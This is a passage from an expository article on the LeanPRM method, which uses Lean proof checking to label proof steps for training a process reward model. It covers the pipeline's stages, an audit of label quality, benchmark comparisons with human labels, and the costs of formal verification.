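The same safeguard could work for mathematical problems, but someone must first write and check the formal statements. Yan and colleagues cite a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs.

### Turning Lean results into step labels

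A correct statement with a valid proof does not guarantee a correct written explanation. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft of a readable account of the Riemann hypothesis proof. The formal proof is complete, but the draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tried to connect the two kinds of proof step by step. They wanted labels for training a process reward model on proofs that have no final answer to match. Their method has four stages:

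1. A Claude model receives a theorem already stated in Lean and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics paired with a piece of Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof.
2. Lean checks the code. If it all compiles, every step is a candidate for the label "correct". Otherwise, the steps before the first failure are candidates for "correct", and the failed step and everything after it for "incorrect".
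3. A second model reviews the result. If the code compiled, the model checks that the sentences say the same mathematics as the code. If a step failed, it decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean syntax was wrong, and may try once to repair the syntax.
4. The researchers discard proofs whose text and code disagree, and those that failed for reasons to do with Lean rather than mathematics.

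The second model is necessary because Lean cannot check the sentences. Without the second model, a false sentence beside valid code would get the label "correct", and a sound sentence beside badly written code would get the label "incorrect". The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps, with no human labels.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine a sample from before the final filtering, without showing it the labels. Claude disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the doubtful failures came from Lean-related problems, which the researchers then removed. Among failures of the two most common mathematical types, which stayed in the data, Claude still considered 26 of 60 steps sound. A successful Lean check is therefore much better evidence for a step than a failed one is against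 it, whereas a crash in Python is stronger evidence against a step than a clean run is for it.

The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on their labels and on PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. Each benchmark in the table has its own accuracy measure, scored from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 had no special training for the task.

| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
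|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

The Lean labels did better on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so the results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which contains proofs of olympiad problems, are more convincing. The Lean labels barely helped on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that their verifier flags true but unjustified steps, which ProcessBench often allows.

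When the verifier had to choose one of 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice, which is a small gain for a filter. The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement came from Lean, because PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs. The researchers did not train a verifier on LeanPRM's proofs with labels from a language model alone.

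### Cost and coverage

Python can check part of almost any solution that involves a calculation, usually within seconds and without a formal statement of the problem. Lean needs a formal statement and can require far more computing power. Xena reports that an attempt to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that compiling succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Competition proofs are much shorter, so the main difficulty in using Lean for training data is probably translating them into Lean rather than computing.

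LeanPRM avoided some of that work by starting from about 17,800 theorems that others had already stated in Lean. Only about 60% of them led to a proof in the final dataset. The theorems were mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory, with some calculus and combinatorics. Translation is getting easier, and Taylor writes that AI now lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers. But a model can misinterpret a problem when translating it, just as it can when solving it.

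Lean has a clear advantage when there is no reference answer. A proof that exactly 16 of the 32 coin sequences have at most 2 heads would confirm the answer of 1/2 without a stored answer. For proof problems, where answer match is impossible, Lean can check the whole formal argument. For numerical problems with reliable reference answers, Python and answer match take much less effort. A learned verifier is still needed to check the text in either case.

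Training such a verifier on Lean labels requires Lean only while preparing the data. The trained model then takes ordinary proofs as input, including those on subjects that are hard to formalise. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested it on written mathematics, so its accuracy on trajectories that mix text and Python is unknown.
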